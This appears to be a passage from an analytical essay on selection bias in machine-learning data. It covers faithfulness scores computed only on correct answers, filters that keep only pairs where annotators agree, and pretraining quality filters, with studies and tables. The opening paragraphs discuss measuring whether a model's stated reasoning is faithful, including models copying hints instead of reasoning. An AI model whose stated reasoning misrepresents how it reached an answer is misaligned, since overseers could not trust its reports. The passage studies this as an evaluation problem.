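The gap is positive for all four models, but the intervals for the last two include zero. Pan and Pan counted missing or unreadable responses as unfaithful, and leaving these out made every gap smaller but still positive.

Difficulty could explain part of the gap, because problems with fewer operations are easier both to solve and to solve again after an edit. To adjust for this, Pan and Pan weighted each of GLM-5.3's correct answers by one over the chance of a correct answer, given the problem's number of operations. This removed only 23–34% of the gap and left the score about 5 to 6 points too high. Correctness was still associated with faithfulness among problems with the same number of operations.

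One possible explanation for the gap is that the model uses a shortcut. A model can answer correctly either by reasoning or by copying a hint, which would make correctness a collider. But Pan and Pan's detector found no use of shortcuts in the main runs, so they leave most of the gap unexplained. They recommend scoring all the reasoning wherever the edited problem has a known answer. Edited problems in ordinary language often have no known answer, and for those Pan and Pan recommend reporting that the score covers only correct answers.

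The study is about evaluation, but its warning also applies to training data. A developer who inspects only accepted solutions may overestimate how faithfully the model reasons across the problems it was given.

### Dropping examples on which annotators disagree

For preference data, annotators see two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and choose the better one. Developers may keep only the pairs on which all annotators agree. Suppose a share p of people prefer A and three annotators vote independently. All three choose A with probability p³ and B with probability (1 − p)³, so keeping only unanimous pairs cubes the odds in favour of A.

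| Share who prefer A | Chance of keeping the pair | Share labelled A among kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% |
| 80% | 52% | 98% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

The filter keeps more of the pairs on which people are united, and it exaggerates the size of the majority on the rest. This doesn't harm a model that only has to name the more popular answer, because the same answer remains more popular. But developers often train a reward model, which scores each answer so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds of preferring the first answer to the second. The filter cubes the odds, which triples every difference. The order of the answers stays the same, but any later training that balances the reward against another goal will give the majority's preferences three times the intended strength.

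The filter reduces B's share of the labels from 20% to 1.5%. This is a benefit if B is wrong and each annotator makes a mistake 20% of the time, but not if a fifth of people really do prefer B, because the labels then underrepresent them. The votes on a single pair are the same in both cases, so the developer has to find out why people disagree in another way, for instance by asking annotators to explain their choices or to vote again. Training on every vote separately would preserve the true shares, but also the mistakes.

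Results from Deas and colleagues suggest that a filter requiring annotators to agree would have very different effects on different questions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Their three annotators, all native speakers of African American Language, reached 0.75 on whether a text contained features of the dialect, but −0.02 on whether it reinforced stereotypes. Deas and colleagues attribute the low stereotype score to differences in personal perspective. They did not test a filter, but one would keep most of the dialect labels. Because the annotators agreed about stereotypes only about as often as chance predicts, their agreement would be weak evidence that the remaining stereotype labels were accurate.

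Dropping disagreements also removes a larger share of rare labels than of common ones. In the 2026 study of harm filters, the two students agreed on whether to remove a text 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. If both voted for removal equally often, these figures imply that each did so in about 17% of cases. After dropping the disagreements, only 11% of the remaining texts would be labelled for removal, so a classifier trained on them would learn to remove fewer texts than either annotator would.

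### Filters that are meant to change the target

Model developers can reply that filters are supposed to change the target. They don't want a model of average web text, with its spam, adverts and broken pages, so a higher loss on such text is not a defect to them. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) explicitly uses "quality" to mean predicted usefulness for training, which it calls a proxy for benchmark performance, not a property of the document itself.

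Good evidence supports the reply. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens, chosen in different ways from the same 200 billion. The table gives accuracy on nine tasks, including MMLU, which tests knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

| Training data | Average of nine tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
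| No quality classifier | 51.6% | 30.3% | 57.5% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| FineWeb-Edu, with a chosen mix of topics and formats | 56.2% | 34.2% | 62.5% |

FineWeb-Edu raised the average by 2.6 points. It also raised perplexity on held-out text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from 12.1 to 14.7. The higher perplexity is acceptable by the reply's standard. The fall on HellaSwag is harder to justify, because the developers wanted a good score on that benchmark too.

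The last row shows that the fall was avoidable. Wettig and colleagues sorted documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, chose how much of each to include, and used the quality score only to rank documents within each combination. HellaSwag accuracy rose by 6.5 points and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Some of the rise is expected because they had tuned the mix to these two tasks, but the average score on the other seven tasks also rose, by 1.6 points.

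In another experiment, the researchers copied only each filter's mix of topics and formats, choosing documents at random within each topic and format. This retained 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM-fastText's. FineWeb-Edu's educational-quality filter thus works largely by favoring certain topics and formats.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that separates the choice of topics from the choice of documents within each topic. Its developers sort documents by topic, drop the 40% that a classifier scores lowest within each topic, and repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. Low scores therefore cannot remove a whole topic, but the classifier can still score one dialect or style higher than another within a topic.

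The reply also leaves the new target unclear, since the evidence suggests that it is not simply the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering could make a model worse at predicting the reference text, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered data, while improving its accuracy on science questions. They attribute this to the filter ignoring the parts of the reference set that resemble ordinary web text. They also built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%, while one trained on web text filtered to resemble it scored 53.8%. These results support filtering, but they leave the benchmarks as the only evidence of what the filter is for.

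Kolossov and colleagues give the reply some theoretical support by proving that biased selection can beat an unbiased scheme. They also show that the best selection rule depends on the fraction of data kept, so a score that works well for keeping 36% of the tokens may not be the best for keeping 9%. But their results assume a fixed target population and a selection rule that does not use the outcomes, and neither condition holds for a quality filter.

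The reply therefore justifies removing spam, but it does not show that every other change is harmless. Benchmarks cannot show this either if they omit the people affected. Deas and colleagues point out that the language benchmarks used to guide data selection are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter could make a model much worse at understanding it without lowering any of the scores developers watch.

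Developers can check how selection affected their model more easily than the clinic can, because a discarded web page still contains all its tokens, while an untested patient has no recorded outcome. A developer can set aside a random sample of pages before filtering, count how many the filter removes from each topic, region and dialect, and measure the trained model's loss on each group, including the pages the filter would have removed.
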